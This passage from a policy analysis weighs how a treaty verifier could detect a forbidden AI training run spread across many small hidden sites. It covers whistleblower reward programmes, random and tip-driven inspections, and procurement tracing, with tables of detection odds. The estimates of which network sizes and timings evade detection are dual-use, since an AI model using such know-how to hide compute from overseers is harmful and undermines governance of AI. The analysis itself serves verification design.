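Most proposals are modelled on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The programme, which Congress created under the Dodd-Frank Act, protects informants from retaliation and pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. It has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in the past decade, according to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy research organisation.

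This is good evidence that insiders respond to a well-funded programme. We can't work out p from it, because the total leaves out frauds that nobody reported. Securities fraud is also common, so the SEC can succeed by catching part of it, while a treaty verifier might need to catch the only network that exists.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same model to violations of American export controls on AI chips. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, reports that it passed unanimously. A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to another Congress Docket entry. The Senate's bill was still waiting in the House in June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips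 Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) on whistleblower.law, the site of a law firm that represents informants.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has made no visible progress since then. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. The article doesn't mention the Act, and the House seems not to have voted on it by early December. Informants can already use some other routes. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which covers matters such as tariff evasion, and a Justice Department pilot programme.

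Even if the act passes, it will pay for reports of illegal exports but not of forbidden training, so it would not cover a domestic company that bought its chips legally and dispersed them over 34 sites. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for reports of unauthorised training runs, which would need no new hardware and work immediately with chips already in use.

The rewards could be large compared with a technician's salary. If the penalty equalled the value of the hardware, an informant would earn between $3 million and $9 million for reporting the 34-site network, and between $160,000 and $480,000 for reporting the two-site network. But penalties can't fund rewards when the cheater is a foreign government, because nobody can collect them. A treaty body would need its own reward fund and a way to bring informants and their families to safety.

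### Private networks and state programmes

MIRI concludes that whistleblowers, inspections and chip tracking together make it "highly unlikely" that a cheater could keep a dispersed run secret. It argues that technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee that all of them would stay silent. Rahman's later paper describes networks of 2 to 4,706 sites and rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private cheaters but low against states.

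A cheater couldn't guarantee silence but may be willing to accept a 10 or 20% risk of a leak. MIRI's conclusion is reasonable for a private network with thousands of sites. For 34 sites, the leak model supports it only if p is well above the values Grimes published, and for two sites the model hardly supports it at all. Detection would then have to come mainly from the other measures.

Rahman rates the programmes low against states because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. People working on a secret government project may also regard it as legal and patriotic, and may face prison or worse for exposing it. Such projects can still leak. Snowden exposed a highly secret one, but only after it had run for about six years, three times as long as the longest training run Rahman considers.

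States can also learn from each other's insiders by recruiting them as spies. Scher and colleagues list both intelligence agencies and whistleblowers among the ways to locate chips. Intelligence agencies don't publish how often such recruitment succeeds, so there is no basis for estimating the rate. Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state, but expects a combination of measures to expose its programme.

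### Inspecting buildings at random

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could order challenge inspections at random or at places they suspect. As a precedent from nuclear arms control, Rahman writes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The comparison is loose because those inspectors mostly visited bases the other side had declared, while inspectors looking for a dispersed network would not know which buildings to visit.

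Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could house a small site. This number is only an assumption, chosen to show the scale of the problem. If s of them contain a site and inspectors visit k at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − s/100,000)^k

| Sites | Chance in one year (18 visits) | Chance in two years (36 visits) | Visits for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
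| 2 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 29,000 |
| 34 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2,000 |
| 625 | 11% | 20% | 110 |
| 4,706 | 58% | 82% | 15 |

At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need more than a century for a 50% chance of finding one of the 34 sites. If there were only 10,000 candidate buildings, their chance of finding one in a year would still be 6%. Random inspections could deter someone from building a network of thousands of sites, but they would hardly affect the smaller networks that are easiest to build.

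Leads greatly improve these odds. If purchase records narrowed the search to 1,000 buildings that included all 34 sites, 18 visits would have a 46% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors acted only on tips and one in ten was correct, they would have an 85% chance of finding a site in a year. Rahman rates challenge inspections as moderately effective against both companies and states. That seems right for inspections that follow a lead, if the state lets the inspectors in.

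Because the MIRI draft lets anyone own sixteen H100s, inspectors would also need a list of small owners. Without one, they could use up their 18 visits on innocent laboratories and companies.

### What one site gives away

Rahman considers inspections especially effective against dispersed training because a single site can provide evidence about the whole operation. MIRI says only that inspectors may find such evidence, since a cheater can disguise the connections between sites.

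Besides network records, investigators can use the chips' serial numbers, which can lead to a seller and to other chips from the same order. They can also look for the people who signed the lease, paid for the electricity and internet connection, and repaired the machines. In a network with few technicians, whoever repaired the machines has probably visited other sites. Records of these transactions are difficult to remove completely because landlords, suppliers and banks have their own copies.

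In a private network, a court could order everyone involved to hand over any evidence they have. A cheating state could prevent this, and it might have installed the chips in a government building without a lease or a commercial order. Inspectors would then learn mainly from the machines and from whatever staff they were allowed to interview.

Closing one site would do little to stop the training. It would remove about 3% of the capacity of a 34-site network, and methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without the lost site. If inspectors closed half the sites halfway through a two-year run, the rest could finish it in at most two more years. Every site that holds a full replica has a copy of the partly trained model, so seizing one copy doesn't take the model away from the cheater.

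Rahman therefore recommends inspecting the suspected sites of a network together instead of one by one. The verifier must then choose between acting at once and waiting to find more sites. An early visit warns the operators, who may destroy records at other sites. But in a month, the 34-site network could perform another 10²⁴ operations, as many as the MIRI draft allows for an entire run. Waiting makes more sense in the first months of a large run than near its end.

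### Following the money

Investigators can also look for a network through its purchases. Rahman argues that financial and procurement intelligence is very well suited to detecting dispersed training, because the larger networks cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and private companies in market economies would find it very hard to hide spending of that size. Investigators could compare organisations' purchases with the computing work they claim to do, and audit those where the two don't match.

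How well this works depends on the size of the run. The $3.8 billion for 4,706 sites is more than most companies could spend without explaining it to shareholders or lenders. The $441 million for 625 sites would stand out in all but the largest technology companies. The $31 million for 34 sites would be conspicuous at a small firm but routine at a big one. The two-site network costs $1.6 million, which would buy four ordinary eight-chip servers, and an order of that size is not unusual.

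A cheater also has to pay for rent, electricity and staff throughout the run. At $100,000 per person a year, 160 employees would cost $32 million over two years, as much as the hardware for the whole 34-site network. Regular payments to a company with no customers, products or published research would give an investigator reason to ask questions. Such payments would be weaker evidence against a large company with many legitimate projects.

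Procurement investigations can also be slow. American authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia products, for more than a year on suspicion of smuggling advanced chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Investigators did notice a suspicious buyer in this case, but a cheater could finish a six-month training run in less time than the investigation has already taken.

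A state can use chips its agencies already own and buy more with classified funds, so foreign investigators would again depend mainly on foreign suppliers' records.

### Few sites for long or many for a short time

Rahman expects some cheaters, including those training the most capable models, to choose a small, slow network over a large, fast one, even though it leaves them exposed for longer.

The leak model mostly supports this for larger runs. Its result depends on the number of insiders multiplied by the number of years, which grows when a cheater hurries because a larger network uses its chips less efficiently. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 sites for two years or at least 625 for six months. With three insiders per site, that is about 200 person-years in the first case and 940 in the second. For 10²⁴ FLOP, hurrying would raise the number of sites from two to about nine, but most of the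 insiders are central staff, so finishing sooner reduces the total risk.

However, a leak helps only if the verifier has time to act on it. The table shows the chance that a tip arrives early enough to stop the run, assuming that each site has three insiders, that p is 0.001, and that a tip eventually leads to the closure of the whole network.

| Time from tip to closure | 34 sites for two years | 625 sites for six months |
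|---|---|---|
| none | 18% | 61% |
| one month | 18% | 54% |
| three months | 16% | 37% |
| six months | 14% | 0% |

A verifier who needs six months to investigate could not stop the short run, even though far more people know about it. If the verifier can act within a month, a short run is much riskier than a longer one. Approving inspections faster could therefore be as valuable as offering informants larger rewards.

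The table includes only tips that arrive after training starts. A cheater first has to buy the chips, find the premises and install everything, which would probably take months for 625 sites. Suspicious orders and tips from installers during those months would give even a slow verifier a chance to stop a six-month run.
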